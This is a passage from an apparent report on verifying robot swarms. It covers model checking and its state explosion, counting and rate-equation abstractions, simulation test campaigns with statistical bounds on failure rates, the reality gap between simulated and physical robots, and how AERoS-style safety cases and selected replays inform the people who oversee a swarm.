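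The drawback is that the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. The cloakroom robots have four working states each, so three robots have 4³ = 64 joint states. Ten have 4¹⁰, about a million, and twenty have 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion. A computer going through a million states per second would need nearly 13 days for twenty robots and some 36,500 years for thirty. Including the robots' positions would add more states.

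Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, included positions by putting the robots on a grid. They checked Alpha, an algorithm whose purpose is to keep robots within radio range of each other. It has three rules:

- A robot normally drives straight ahead.
- If it loses contact with another robot and has too few contacts left, it turns round.
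- If it regains contact, it turns in a random direction.

The requirement that all the robots would eventually be connected did not hold. With three robots on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, the model checker found a sequence in which one robot loses contact and all three then drive south for ever. (Such grids can wrap around, so that a robot leaving at the bottom comes back at the top.) This never ends because the robots keep pace with each other, so none of them loses or regains contact, and no rule makes a robot turn. A reader might have worked that out from the three rules, but probably only after seeing the example.

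On an 8 by 8 grid, each robot could be in any of 64 cells, face any of four directions, and have either of two values for one further variable. One robot therefore had 512 possible states, and three robots had 512³, or about 134 million. Earlier researchers had been unable to go beyond this size. Antuña and colleagues reduced the number of states by describing every robot's position relative to one of them, so that a group that had only shifted or rotated no longer counted as a new state. On a 6 by 6 grid, this cut the time for three robots from almost ten hours to seven minutes.

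They used a PC with 4 gigabytes of memory, and a modern machine could handle only slightly more robots. Each extra robot multiplies the number of states by 512, so a computer 500 times as powerful could handle roughly one more. The grid is also a simplification. Robots on it jump from cell to cell and cannot clip each other's corners, so finding no problems on the grid does not rule out such collisions between real robots.

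### Counting robots instead of following them

If the robots are identical, people often do not care which robot is in which state, so an engineer can record only how many are searching, picking up, carrying and dropping off. Twenty robots and four states give 23 × 22 × 21 ÷ 6 = 1,771 possible sets of counts, which a computer can search in an instant.

| Robots | Joint states, four per robot | Counts only | Counts that also record who is in the amber zone |
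|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 20 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 286 | 19,448 |
| 20 | About 1.1 trillion | 1,771 | 888,030 |

Counting the robots in each state makes the model smaller, but it doesn't record which robot is where. One robot carrying and nineteen searching is a single entry whether the carrier is at the deposit wall or in front of the fire exit, so the counts can't be used to check the limits on the two zones. Engineers can restore some of this detail by also recording whether each robot is in the amber zone. This doubles the states to eight, as the last column shows, and the total for twenty robots is still manageable. However, engineers would then have to specify how likely a robot is to wander into the zone, which depends on the positions that the counts leave out.

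*Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) adds that counting works only for swarms whose robots all behave alike. A robot with a worn wheel that takes twice as long to lift a box needs its own category, and each new category makes the count larger.

Rate equations simplify further and follow only the average share of robots in each state. Let S, P, C and D be the shares that are searching, picking up, carrying and dropping off. The equation for searching robots might be:

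change in S per time step = 0.25 D + 0.02 P − 0.045 S

Suppose each searching robot has a 0.045 chance of starting to pick up a box in each step, as in the earlier example with Pa at 0.1 and Ps at 0.05. The other numbers here are invented. In each step, 18 per cent of the robots picking up succeed and start carrying, while 2 per cent run out of time and go back to searching. Of those carrying, 5 per cent reach the deposit area or run out of time, and start dropping off. A quarter of those dropping off finish and go back to searching. Whatever the robots are doing at the start, the shares settle where as many robots enter each state as leave it. With twenty robots, about nine will be searching, two picking up, seven carrying and one or two dropping off. As long as there are boxes to find, the swarm puts one down roughly every three steps.

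An organiser could do this on a spreadsheet, but *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) warns that such models are only as reliable as their statistical assumptions. The cloakroom equations assume that the robots mix evenly, so that a carrying robot always has the same chance of reaching the deposit area. If seven robots jam along the wall, the 5 per cent figure is wrong, and the equations will keep predicting deposits that do not happen.

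Averages also mislead about rare events. An average of 0.01 robots in the red zone over a 200-second trial amounts to two seconds with a robot in front of the fire exit, when the limit allows none. Averages are also misleading when a swarm can settle into either of two behaviours. If half the runs end as a flock and half as a ring, the average describes a swarm that is half aligned and half rotating, which no run produced.

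### What a proof covered in a swarm of flashing robots

Grids and counts both leave out quantities that change continuously, such as time and distance. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) tried to keep these quantities by modelling swarms as hybrid systems, which combine them with separate states like those of a state machine.

The swarm's task was to flash in unison. Each robot has a clock that runs from 0 to 1, at which point the robot flashes its light and the clock restarts. When one robot flashes, the others multiply their clocks by a fixed number, say 1.3, and any clock that reaches 1 restarts at once. For example, if one robot flashes while two others are at 0.5 and 0.9, the 0.5 becomes 0.65 and the 0.9 becomes 1.17, so the robot at 1.17 restarts together with the one that flashed. After enough flashes all the clocks agree, although no rule requires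 it.

Schupp and colleagues used software that calculates the whole range of values each clock could have at every moment, overestimating the range so as not to miss a possibility. Their first models worked with at most seven robots, and the runs stopped after 20 changes of state, too early to show that the robots would synchronise. After several improvements, they proved synchronisation for up to 280 robots, with the largest case taking just under four minutes. They also ran the software with 400 robots, but those runs again stopped after 20 changes and did not establish synchronisation.

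The reason for using this method is to cover many starts at once, but in the 280-robot result every clock began at one exact value. An ordinary simulation would have shown much the same. When Schupp and colleagues let each clock start anywhere within a range of a hundredth of a cycle, the software proved synchronisation for two robots. With three, it had not finished after a minute and thousands of cases. Nobody can start a real swarm from exactly known values, so the two-robot result is more informative for an overseer than the 280-robot one.

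A longer time limit might have settled the case of three robots. But this swarm is far simpler than one searching a smoky warehouse. It has one rule and one quantity per robot, and the robots do not move.

### Results for any number of robots

A proof for a swarm of five robots does not cover a swarm of six, and a swarm may gain or lose members during a mission. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026), which is about software processes, explains that covering every size is difficult because the number of participants is unknown, so there are infinitely many systems to analyse.

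There are ways round this for some designs. Antuña and colleagues mention other work on Alpha that identifies a cut-off, a model whose behaviour represents swarms of any size, so checking that model is enough. Another way is to reason about a single robot and what it can sense around it, which doesn't depend on how many robots are further away. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* does this for robots that arrange themselves into a chosen pattern. Its proof procedure can show that, in a swarm of any size, the robots never collide or split into separate groups, and eventually complete the pattern. However, the robots' behaviour was designed with such a proof in mind, and a similar method may not work for an existing swarm.

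Furbach, Clorius and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms (Technical Report)*, present a result that covers any number of machines in the same role, but it concerns messages instead of movement. Each machine keeps a log of events and can go on working while disconnected. In their warehouse example, a transport vehicle requests a part, a forklift delivers it and reports where, and the vehicle confirms the pickup. A door may close between requests. Engineers write this sequence once, as a protocol for the whole swarm, and derive each machine's program from it. The theory guarantees that once every report has reached every machine, they all agree on what happened and the agreed history follows the protocol.

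This remains true if several forklifts share the work. When two of them answer the same request, every machine accepts the earlier report and ignores the later one. But the second forklift may already have put down a part that nobody will collect, and the guarantee does not cover collisions between the two on the way. It would therefore give an overseer more reason to trust the swarm's records than to trust how the forklifts move.

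Furbach and colleagues also let engineers verify two protocols separately and then join them through a shared role, such as a transport vehicle that serves both a warehouse and a factory. This partly addresses the concern about overlapping systems in Devitt's endnote, but only where the designers planned the overlap.

For movement, engineers can have the robots check for danger as they go instead of predicting what the whole group will do. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, did this with small drones outdoors. Each drone calculates a box containing every place it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts it. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it takes avoiding action. They made 140 flights, counting each drone separately. These included six group flights of eight drones, which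 avoided all collisions.

Each check took about half a second, most of it spent on radio transmission, so a larger swarm would strain the radio more than the computers. The boxes are deliberately too big, which causes false alarms. In one comparison, two boxes overlapped when the computer had a thousandth of a second to calculate them, but not when it had a twentieth of a second. People preparing to oversee such a swarm can learn in advance that the drones will dodge each other while the radio works, but not where the dodging will take them, because each dodge changes the positions the other drones react to.

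### Rings, flocks and other stable patterns

Some swarms are easier to predict because they settle into one of a few patterns, called attractors, and return to it after a small disturbance. Similarly, a marble on a tray with two hollows ends up in one of them, and a light tap does not move it to the other. The flock and the ring that Brown and colleagues simulated are both attractors.

This gives people much less to keep in mind. A hundred robots have a hundred positions and headings, but an overseer who trusts the attractors only has to know whether the swarm is a ring or a flock. A later paper, *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, 2016), draws the whole swarm as a state machine with two states. A plan for watching over a site could then have just three steps: travel there as a flock, switch to a ring to circle the site, and switch back to leave.

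Switching a swarm between a flock and a ring takes more care than the diagram suggests. In the simulations, an operator steered some of the robots while the rest reacted to their neighbours. Pulling the steered robots towards a point usually turned a flock into a ring, if there were enough of them and they gave enough weight to the operator's command. Pulling them towards a distant point turned a ring into a flock, but the flock was stretched out and usually became a ring again once the steering stopped. Steering the robots' headings instead produced a flock that lasted. An operator who did not know this could see a flock form, stop paying attention and later find the robots circling again.

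The researchers admit that the evidence from these experiments is fairly weak because both the robots and the operator were simulated. The robots also moved in an open plane, and a ring might not hold together in a building full of pillars. Brown and colleagues saw only rings and flocks from random starts when robots lined up over a greater distance than they kept apart, but nobody proved that other patterns are impossible. Many useful swarms don't settle into such patterns. In the cloakroom equations, for example, the shares become steady while individual robots keep wandering.

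### Whether emergence depends on the observer

A person may recognise a stable pattern and still be wrong about what produces it. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, take six objects that move round a circle, evenly spaced and at a constant speed, and describe four ways this could come about:

- They are parts of one rigid object, like the seats of a merry-go-round.
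- They are separate but do not react to each other, because outside forces or fixed paths carry them round.
- Each turns one way when it detects something in front of it and the other way when it does not, and the circle results from their reactions.
- Each follows a program written to produce the circle, which keeps it circling a target and evenly spaced from its neighbours.

Someone who sees only the movements cannot tell these apart. Researchers had already argued that whether a pattern counts as emergent depends on how closely an observer looks and how much of the surroundings they take in. Vega and Nowzari add that it also depends on what the observer knows about the system's inner workings. Two people watching the same system at the same moment can therefore disagree about what type of emergence it shows, or whether it shows any, and a person's answer may change as they learn more.

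One can object that this confuses the robots with people's knowledge of them. Whether a pattern is written in a robot's program is a fact about the program, and an observer who takes the merry-go-round for a swarm is mistaken. Vega and Nowzari report that some definitions exclude the observer's knowledge for this kind of reason. The objection seems right about the word "emergence", but it helps less in deciding when a swarm is "understood", because understanding depends on the person. The engineer who wrote the cloakroom program and the officer who has watched it a hundred times may both say they understand it but mean different things.

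Vega and Nowzari point out that systems that look alike in controlled conditions can behave very differently when disturbed. If one of the six robots is removed, the others will leave a gap if they follow fixed paths, or close up if they keep themselves evenly spaced. If each robot only reacts to what is in front of it, the circle might re-form at another size or break up, and even the engineer may have to run the system to find out which. People who have only watched the undisturbed circle have no basis for predicting which of these will happen. A claim that a swarm is understood would be more accurate if it specified who understands it and for which disturbances. It could be checked by asking that person to predict what will happen before a robot is removed.

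## Testing the swarm in simulation at speed

When nobody can predict a swarm's behaviour from its rules, engineers have to run it, and simulation is the cheapest way to do so. A simulated crash damages no robots, and software can repeat a mission thousands of times overnight. Devitt's proposal depends heavily on these runs because they produce the results that people later study.

### Running a test campaign

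Testers for the fire service that wants thirty small aircraft to search a damaged warehouse begin by listing the events they want to rule out, such as an aircraft hitting a firefighter or the group leaving an aisle unsearched. A computer has to recognise each event, so the testers need exact definitions. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives some for the cloakroom swarm. A box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are in the deposit area and no robot is touching it, and a collision counts as high-impact above half a metre per second.

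The testers then need scenarios, which they can draw quickly with the right software. In *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming*, Hunt, Ryan and colleagues (2023) present a simulator in which an operator places aircraft, hazards and possible casualties on an online map. They estimate that an operator could reproduce the site of a recent natural disaster within five minutes.

Deciding which scenarios to draw is harder. According to the AERoS requirements, the cloakroom swarm should cope with up to four objects per square metre, counting boxes and robots. In a room 3.7 metres square, that means about 55 objects, whereas the published trials had eight. Another requirement limits robots to 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a guest. A guest standing in the middle of that room would be within three metres of every robot, so a scenario with a guest would test a much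 slower swarm.

Within each scenario, the testers vary settings such as the number of aircraft, their starting positions and the range of their radios. They also introduce faults. The AERoS requirements cover normal operation, faults that the swarm should tolerate, and the worst acceptable case. In one fault, a tenth of the robots lose all communication. In another, half of the robots lose the motors on half of their wheels.

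Some requirements are untestable. The cloakroom swarm should have fewer than one high-impact collision a day, and that figure should rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose communication. Testers would have to count millions of collisions to detect a 0.1 per cent rise, which would take millions of simulated days at less than one collision a day. A looser limit that testers can check would be more useful.

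The software runs each combination of settings many times with different random numbers, since wandering robots take a different route each time. It logs every violation with the random numbers that produced it, so somebody can replay the case slowly. Near misses are worth logging too.

Once the engineers know what went wrong, they change a rule or a limit and repeat all the tests, including those the swarm had already passed, because the change can cause new failures. For example, if robots start treating the amber line as a wall, they may jam along it. If engineers keep adjusting a program until it passes the same tests, it may end up passing only those tests. To guard against this, they can use new random numbers each time and hold back a few scenarios until the end.

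### Simple and detailed simulators

A low-fidelity simulator leaves out most of the physics. It might model each robot as a disc that moves at a set speed and sees perfectly up to a fixed distance. A high-fidelity simulator also calculates effects such as friction, collision forces and sensor noise, which takes more computing power. According to *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, simulating thousands of robots in detail needed more computing power than anyone could reasonably provide in 2023.

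Engineers can remove one source of error by running the robots' exact code in the simulator instead of writing the controller twice. *Pogosim* (2025) describes a fast simulator that does this for swarm robots six centimetres across. This method does not remove mistakes in the simulated physics.

Adding detail to a simulation does not always help. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026), which deals with single robots, warns that controllers can come to rely on a simulator's quirks, for instance by taking shortcuts through places a real robot could not go. It also cites a finding that simpler simulation can lead to better navigation in the real world.

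Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, chose a simple simulator on purpose. They first measured some small wheeled robots and found that, at full throttle, three of them averaged 28, 26 and 27 centimetres a second. They gave the simulated robots similar differences. Each robot turned left when it saw another and right when it did not, which at some settings makes the group drive in a circle. To recognise a circle, they compared the distances of the nearest and farthest robots from the centre of the group:

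circle score = (farthest − nearest) ÷ nearest

A perfect circle scores 0. If the nearest robot is 1 metre from the centre and the farthest 1.15 metres, the score is 0.15, and anything under 0.2 counted as a well-shaped circle. Vega and colleagues used 56 simulations with different speeds and turning rates to map which settings make the robots form a circle, split into separate groups or collide in clusters. They then tried nine of these settings with physical robots, and five gave the result on the map.

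Five out of nine was good enough for them to decide which physical experiments to try first, and they got a real circle within a few attempts. The same rate would not be good enough for an officer using the map to decide whether a swarm would hold together.

A malfunction in the physical experiments led Vega and colleagues to simulate a scenario they had not thought of before. A faulty robot kept missing the one in front of it and drifted inwards, which broke up the circle. They went back to the simulator, gave one robot a different program from the rest and found a new pattern, a ring with one robot at its centre.

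### How many runs are enough

Suppose that the swarm fails in a share p of all runs and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row go well is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a swarm fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. Testers who see none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, that limit is 1 in 1,000. The "95 per cent" means that if the swarm failed on average once in 1,000 runs, only about one in twenty sets of 3,000 runs would show no failures.

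The table shows what can be concluded from clean runs of a 30-minute mission and how long the runs take. At 100 times real speed, each run takes 18 seconds on one machine. The rows for five and ten runs use the exact formula because the approximation is too rough for so few runs.

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time at 100 times real speed | Time at real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
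| 5 | 45% | 1.5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 10 | 26% | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 30 minutes | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5 hours | 500 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 hours | 1,500 hours |

A detailed simulator that runs no faster than real time would need two months for the last row, unless the testers split the runs among many machines. If one run fails, the testers need about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to support "under 1 in 1,000". If they change the rules to fix the failure, they have to start the count again, because the earlier runs tested a different program.

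Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on the use. A fire service that flew 200 searches a year could expect a failure every five years, which matters little if a failure means a dented aircraft but a great deal if it means a missed survivor. The AERoS requirements specify "a sufficient number" of repeats but give no figure. Once somebody has decided how often the swarm may fail, the 3/n rule gives the number of repeats needed.

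The bound holds only for the conditions in the runs. Suppose one warehouse in fifty has its loading doors open, and the swarm always fails there. If the testers draw their warehouses at random from real ones, about 60 of the 3,000 runs will have open doors, and they will notice the failures. If they simulate only closed doors, they will report a failure rate under 1 in 1,000 for a swarm that fails once in fifty missions. More runs with closed doors would increase their confidence but would not correct the error.

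Testers cannot simulate every combination of settings. Ten settings with five values each have 9,765,625 combinations, and at 18 seconds per run, a single machine would take about five and a half years to run each combination once. A few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of values from any two settings. This helps testers find failures that occur only when two settings have particular values, but they can still miss failures that require three.

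### Searching for failures

Most randomly chosen missions go well, so testers learn little from them. A search uses each run's result to choose the next run. The software scores how close a run came to failure, for example by the smallest distance between any two aircraft. If that distance was 2 metres with twenty aircraft and 1.4 metres with twenty-five, the software keeps twenty-five aircraft and changes something else, such as the wind. It continues until two aircraft collide or no change brings them any closer.

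*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a search of this kind for collisions in simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones that receive false position signals. Larger swarms are denser, which already makes collisions harder to avoid. But the search took longer as the swarm grew, because the drones affected each other in more complicated ways.

The software can also report a failure where there is none, so somebody has to check what it finds. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), an automated search of a control system for small drones returned 11 suspected faults. The system's lead software architect reviewed the logs with one of the researchers and accepted eight of the faults as real. Seven involved how the system switched between states and modes, and the eighth was in the autopilot's code. People can check 11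 cases by hand, but a search that returned a thousand would need another way of sorting them.

A search cannot show how often a swarm fails in normal use. If it finds 40 collisions in 500 runs, the normal collision rate isn't 8 per cent, because the software picked conditions likely to cause collisions. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures either, since its runs are not independent. Testers therefore need a search to find failures worth fixing, and then a fresh random sample to estimate how often the swarm still fails.

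### The storage robots and the fire exit

Abeywickrama and colleagues tested their cloakroom swarm in a simple simulator, in a detailed one and with physical robots to see whether the results supported each other, which they call a corroborative approach. The main requirement was to keep the fire exit clear, with no robot in the red zone and at most one in the amber. They also checked the limit on stationary robots in simulation. In each 200-second trial, the boxes stood in the same places and the robots started at random positions in the deposit area.

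In the simple simulator, the robots recognise every object without error, and boxes vanish as soon as a robot delivers them. The detailed simulator adds gravity, friction, realistic collisions and noise, and delivered boxes stay where they are and can get in the way. Its control program can be loaded directly onto the physical robots. In the physical trials, cameras around the room tracked reflective markers on the robots, so errors in the robots' own sensors could not distort the evidence. Tape on the floor marked the zones for observers and had no effect on the robots.

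| Test | Trials | Average time with a robot in the red zone | Share of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 1,000 | 14 seconds | 7% |
| Detailed simulator | 10 | 46 seconds | 23% |
| Physical robots | 5 | 73 seconds | 37% |

In the detailed simulator, the amber zone held more than one robot for 11 seconds and a single robot for 31 seconds. With the physical robots, these times averaged 44 and 80 seconds. Abeywickrama and colleagues obtained the two simulator figures by feeding the averaged simulation data into a model checker.

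All three tests therefore show that the swarm breaks the requirement, which is enough for a developer to justify a change. The size of the violation differed, with the physical robots blocking the exit for about five times as long as those in the simple simulator. This difference did not affect the verdict because the requirement was an absolute ban. If it had allowed a robot in the red zone for up to 10 per cent of the time, the swarm would have passed in the simple simulator and failed in both other tests.

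Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected the figures to differ. The two simulators implement the random walk, collision avoidance and positioning differently, and small inaccuracies add up over a trial. Chance could also account for some of the difference, because ten and five trials are very few for robots that wander at random, and more physical trials would have cost too much. The cameras also lost sight of robots, for example when a robot was underneath a box. They captured positions for 79 to 90 per cent of the recorded time, with one gap of almost 23 seconds.

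A rough calculation suggests that the physical figure is plausible. The red zone covers about 11.5 per cent of the floor, so if five robots were equally likely to be anywhere, at least one would be in it 46 per cent of the time. Nothing in the program keeps the robots away from the exit, so one would expect a result near that figure. The physical robots came fairly close to it, although they started on the far side of the room.

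The simple simulator also revealed a problem that Abeywickrama and colleagues did not check with the physical robots. The simulated robots spent more time avoiding things than working, and could end up in a livelock, where they keep moving out of each other's way without getting anything done. The researchers plan to add random time limits to avoidance. For the fire exit, they suggest a radio beacon that the robots would recognise and stay away from. The researchers would then have to repeat the tests.

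Verification engineers found one fault without any robot trial. In the first version of the simple simulator, a robot went straight from picking up a box back to searching, with no state for dropping it off. The designers then added that state. Without it, deliveries were instantaneous, so the simulator could not show robots queuing or jamming while they put boxes down. Abeywickrama and colleagues concluded that designers and verification engineers should in future review the state machine together before anyone builds the simulation.

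### Why success in simulation may not carry over

The reality gap is the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on real robots. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), it consists of many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical process that the simulator reproduces badly. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) points out that the organisation of a decentralised swarm lies mostly in the relations between robots, so a robot that turns a little too slowly because of one of these gaps also affects its neighbours.

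The size of the gap depends heavily on how engineers made the controller. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared Chocolate, a member of the AutoMoDe family, with nine ways of optimising neural networks. Chocolate builds a state machine from six ready-made behaviours and six switching conditions. The paper also included a random walk as a baseline, in which robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle and then turn by a random amount.

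Each method had to produce controllers for five missions, including gathering on a black patch, making round trips between two places, and driving through a gate in the right direction. Every method used the same simulator, had 200,000 simulation runs for each design, and produced ten controllers per mission. Hasselmann and colleagues then put the controllers, unchanged, on 20 real robots, each seven centimetres across.

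In simulation, the neural networks did about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better. On the real robots, they did only marginally better than the random walk. Chocolate also lost some performance, but far less, and its robots moved much as they had in simulation. Robots with neural networks tended to cluster against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues think friction was the likely cause, because simulated robots slipped past each other and along walls where real ones got stuck. Small differences between robots probably also kept them from driving in the orderly circles seen in simulation. Both problems were worse where the robots were crowded.

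The random walk performed about as well on the real robots as in simulation, so the simulator can't have been very inaccurate. Hasselmann and colleagues argue that the neural networks had overfitted, meaning the optimiser had adjusted them to details of the simulator that do not exist in reality. Chocolate is limited to a small set of behaviours, so it has fewer ways to fit such details.

Overseers therefore have two reasons to prefer controllers made of simple, prepared parts: people can read them, and simulations of them are more trustworthy. However, the result does not show that readability causes good transfer. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute good transfer to the small number of options, so a neural network with tight enough restrictions might transfer well too.

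### Predicting the gap with an altered simulator

A controller that relies on the quirks of one simulator should do worse in another. Engineers can check this without any robots by altering the simulator they used for the design and running the controller in it again. In *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, the altered version differs in its noise: how far the proximity, light and ground sensor readings stray, how often messages between robots get lost, and how irregularly the wheels turn.

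Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, tested how well this predicts reality. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 45 missions, for which real-robot results already existed. For each controller, they compared the predicted score with the real one:

error = ((predicted − real) ÷ real)²

If the simulator predicts 20 deliveries and the robots make 10, the error is 1. Ligot and Birattari found a median error of 1 when they used the simulator in which the controllers had been designed. With the best altered simulator, the median fell to 0.26, which corresponds to predicting about 15 deliveries when the robots make 10.

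The type of controller made much more difference. For neural networks in their original simulator, the median error was almost 26, equivalent to predicting 61 deliveries when the robots made 10. It was 0.1 for state machines and similar modular controllers, and 0.08 for controllers written by people. An error of that size is equivalent to predicting about 13 deliveries instead of 10, and the altered simulators hardly improved on it.

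Engineers often need to know which of two controllers is better. Ligot and Birattari made 43,520 such comparisons. The original simulator identified the better controller in 47 per cent of cases and the altered simulator in 54 per cent, so neither did much better than chance. The altered simulator was right in 67 per cent of cases when the two controllers were made by different kinds of method. An organiser who picks the version of a swarm with the higher simulated score may therefore well pick the worse one.

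The altered simulator was useful because the controllers had not been designed in it, rather than because it was more realistic. Ligot and Birattari designed controllers in each simulator for two missions. With the original simulator, Chocolate's controllers lost on average 29 per cent of their performance when moved to real robots, and a basic neural method's lost 81 per cent. With the altered simulator, the losses were about the same, at 25 and 86 per cent.

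Testers could add this check to a campaign with little extra work by running the final version of the swarm in several altered simulators and measuring how much the results change. If the swarm keeps clear of the exit in one simulator but blocks it in another with slightly noisier wheels, they should not trust the good result. Ligot and Birattari expect such checks to reduce the number of physical tests but never to replace them.

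### Where the gap stood in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments suggest that a swarm's general behaviour often carries over from simulation to real robots, while its measured performance changes. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) used a method similar to Vega and Zhu's and the same kind of wheeled robot. The real robots reproduced the simulated behaviours at a high rate, with some discrepancies. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), controllers trained on demonstrations produced recognisable behaviour on real robots, except for one that gathered the robots together when it was meant to spread them out.

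The real robots in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* had built-in collision protection that the researchers had left out of the simulator. It made them slow down, turn away or stop farther apart than in simulation, and in one mission they did better because of it. Since a safety device can change what the whole group does, the simulation has to include it.

*IDEA* (2026), which presents a training method for groups of robots, reports no collisions in its real-world tests. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), researchers tested a single drone's controller in a second, more detailed simulator before flying it. Over 100 simulated flights, the average deepest intrusion into the space around an obstacle rose from 0.1 millimetres in the first simulator to 18.8 in the second, and the worst was 97.1. These results gave them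 a figure for the extra safety margin to add. They then flew ten of the 100 test cases for real, without any intrusion. This is encouraging, but by the arithmetic above, ten clean flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

A perfect safety record in simulation can also hide differences between controllers. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compares two ways of training racing drones. Neither produced any crashes or collisions in simulation, but one led to substantially higher rates of both in real flight.

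Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, ran one controller for connected vehicles in a simulator, in a detailed digital copy of their laboratory and on physical vehicles. They traced the loss of performance to the increasing realism of the environment and to differences in how the control software was organised in the simulator and on the vehicles. Engineers can find the software differences by inspection.

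Most of this evidence comes from small groups in laboratories. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) simulated 8 to 48 robots but tested only eight real ones, in an arena of three metres by one. Even there, the real robots faced changing light, hidden tags, uneven friction and delayed messages. Hasselmann and colleagues found that crowding made the discrepancies between simulation and reality worse, so it would be risky to assume that a small discrepancy with eight robots stays small with 48.

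### From test results to a safety argument

A campaign leaves the testers with thousands of logs, several simulators that disagree and a few physical trials. Somebody who has to approve the swarm needs to know what all this adds up to. AERoS is a process for organising such evidence. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted it from existing guidance on machine-learning components, because the robot safety standards they reviewed deal with robots one at a time and not with what a group does. It has six stages:

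1. Scope. Engineers describe the swarm and its surroundings, identify hazards such as a blocked passage, and derive safety requirements for the swarm as a whole.
2. Requirements. They turn these into measurable limits for normal operation, tolerable faults and the worst case. For the cloakroom, a specialist in safety-critical systems reviewed the limits, and the team tried out all but one of them in simulation.
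3. Data. They decide which environments and faults to test and how to divide the trials evenly among them. They also fix what each robot may know, for instance only what robots within five metres tell it.
4. Behaviour. They design the robots' rules, by hand or with an optimiser, and test whether the swarm does its job.
5. Verification. They check each safety requirement with a method that suits it. Broken wheels are easier to test in simulation or on real robots, while a probability model suits the question of how long robots stand still.
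6. Deployment. They put the program on the physical robots, record where they expect real use to differ from the tests, and test again in conditions where they can shut down the whole swarm in an emergency.

The engineers can return to an earlier stage whenever they find a problem. At each stage, they fill in a template for part of the safety argument. The template is a diagram that links every claim to the claims and evidence supporting it. Together, the six diagrams form the swarm's safety case.

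For the fire exit, the main claim might be that robots do not block it. Narrower claims under it would be that the robots stay out of the red zone in simulation, that they still do so when some of them lose communication, and that the simulated robots move enough like the real ones. The evidence for the last claim would include the 14, 46 and 73 seconds from the three tests. A reviewer could see that the main claim is false for the present swarm and that, even after a repair, a clean result from the simple simulator would need supporting evidence from the physical robots.

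The diagram does not specify how much evidence is enough. A box labelled "simulation results" may represent ten runs or ten thousand, and the reviewer has to ask which conditions the runs covered and who chose them. AERoS also excludes robots that learn, although Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest combining it with the machine-learning guidance it came from. They leave a worked example of the entire process to future work, so readers cannot easily tell how long the argument would be even for five robots, or whether the person running the cloakroom could follow it.

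## What people learn from being shown a simulated swarm

A computer can run 3,000 simulated half-hour missions in less than a day, but watching them all would take 50 hours, even at 30 times real speed. Each mission lasts a minute at that speed, so an officer with an hour can watch only 60, and someone has to choose which ones.

Suppose the swarm fails in three of the 3,000 runs. If the officer watches 60 runs chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 6 per cent. If the engineers include all three failures in the 60, the failure rate in the runs the officer watches is fifty times the rate in the full set. The officer needs to see the failures to learn what can go wrong, and also needs to be told that there were only 3 in 3,000 runs, because the selected runs don't show how rare failures are.

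Whoever picks the runs shapes what the fire officers understand, even without meaning to mislead them. An engineer might leave out a run in which an aircraft passes two metres from a firefighter, because it broke no limit, but a fire officer would probably want to stop the replay there. It seems sensible to split the hour of replays between runs chosen at random, bad cases chosen by the engineers, and runs that the officers pick from a list.

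### Ways of showing the results

Changing the speed of a replay also changes how much time an operator seems to have to act. At 30 times real speed, a jam that builds up over four minutes takes eight seconds and looks sudden, while a three-second near miss lasts a tenth of a second. At a twentieth of real speed, the same near miss lasts a minute, and a viewer may conclude that any alert operator would have prevented it. The speeded-up and slowed-down simulations that Devitt proposes would be less likely to mislead viewers if they also showed the critical moments once at real speed.

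Engineers can instead show a typical run and the worst one. They have to choose what to measure "typical" by, though, because a run that covers a typical area may bring the aircraft unusually close to people. Viewers also tend to remember the worst run. Officers who have seen thirty aircraft pile up in a doorway may refuse to use a swarm that does this once in 3,000 searches, or they may prepare for the pile-up and overlook a more common but less dramatic failure, such as batteries running out before the last aisle.

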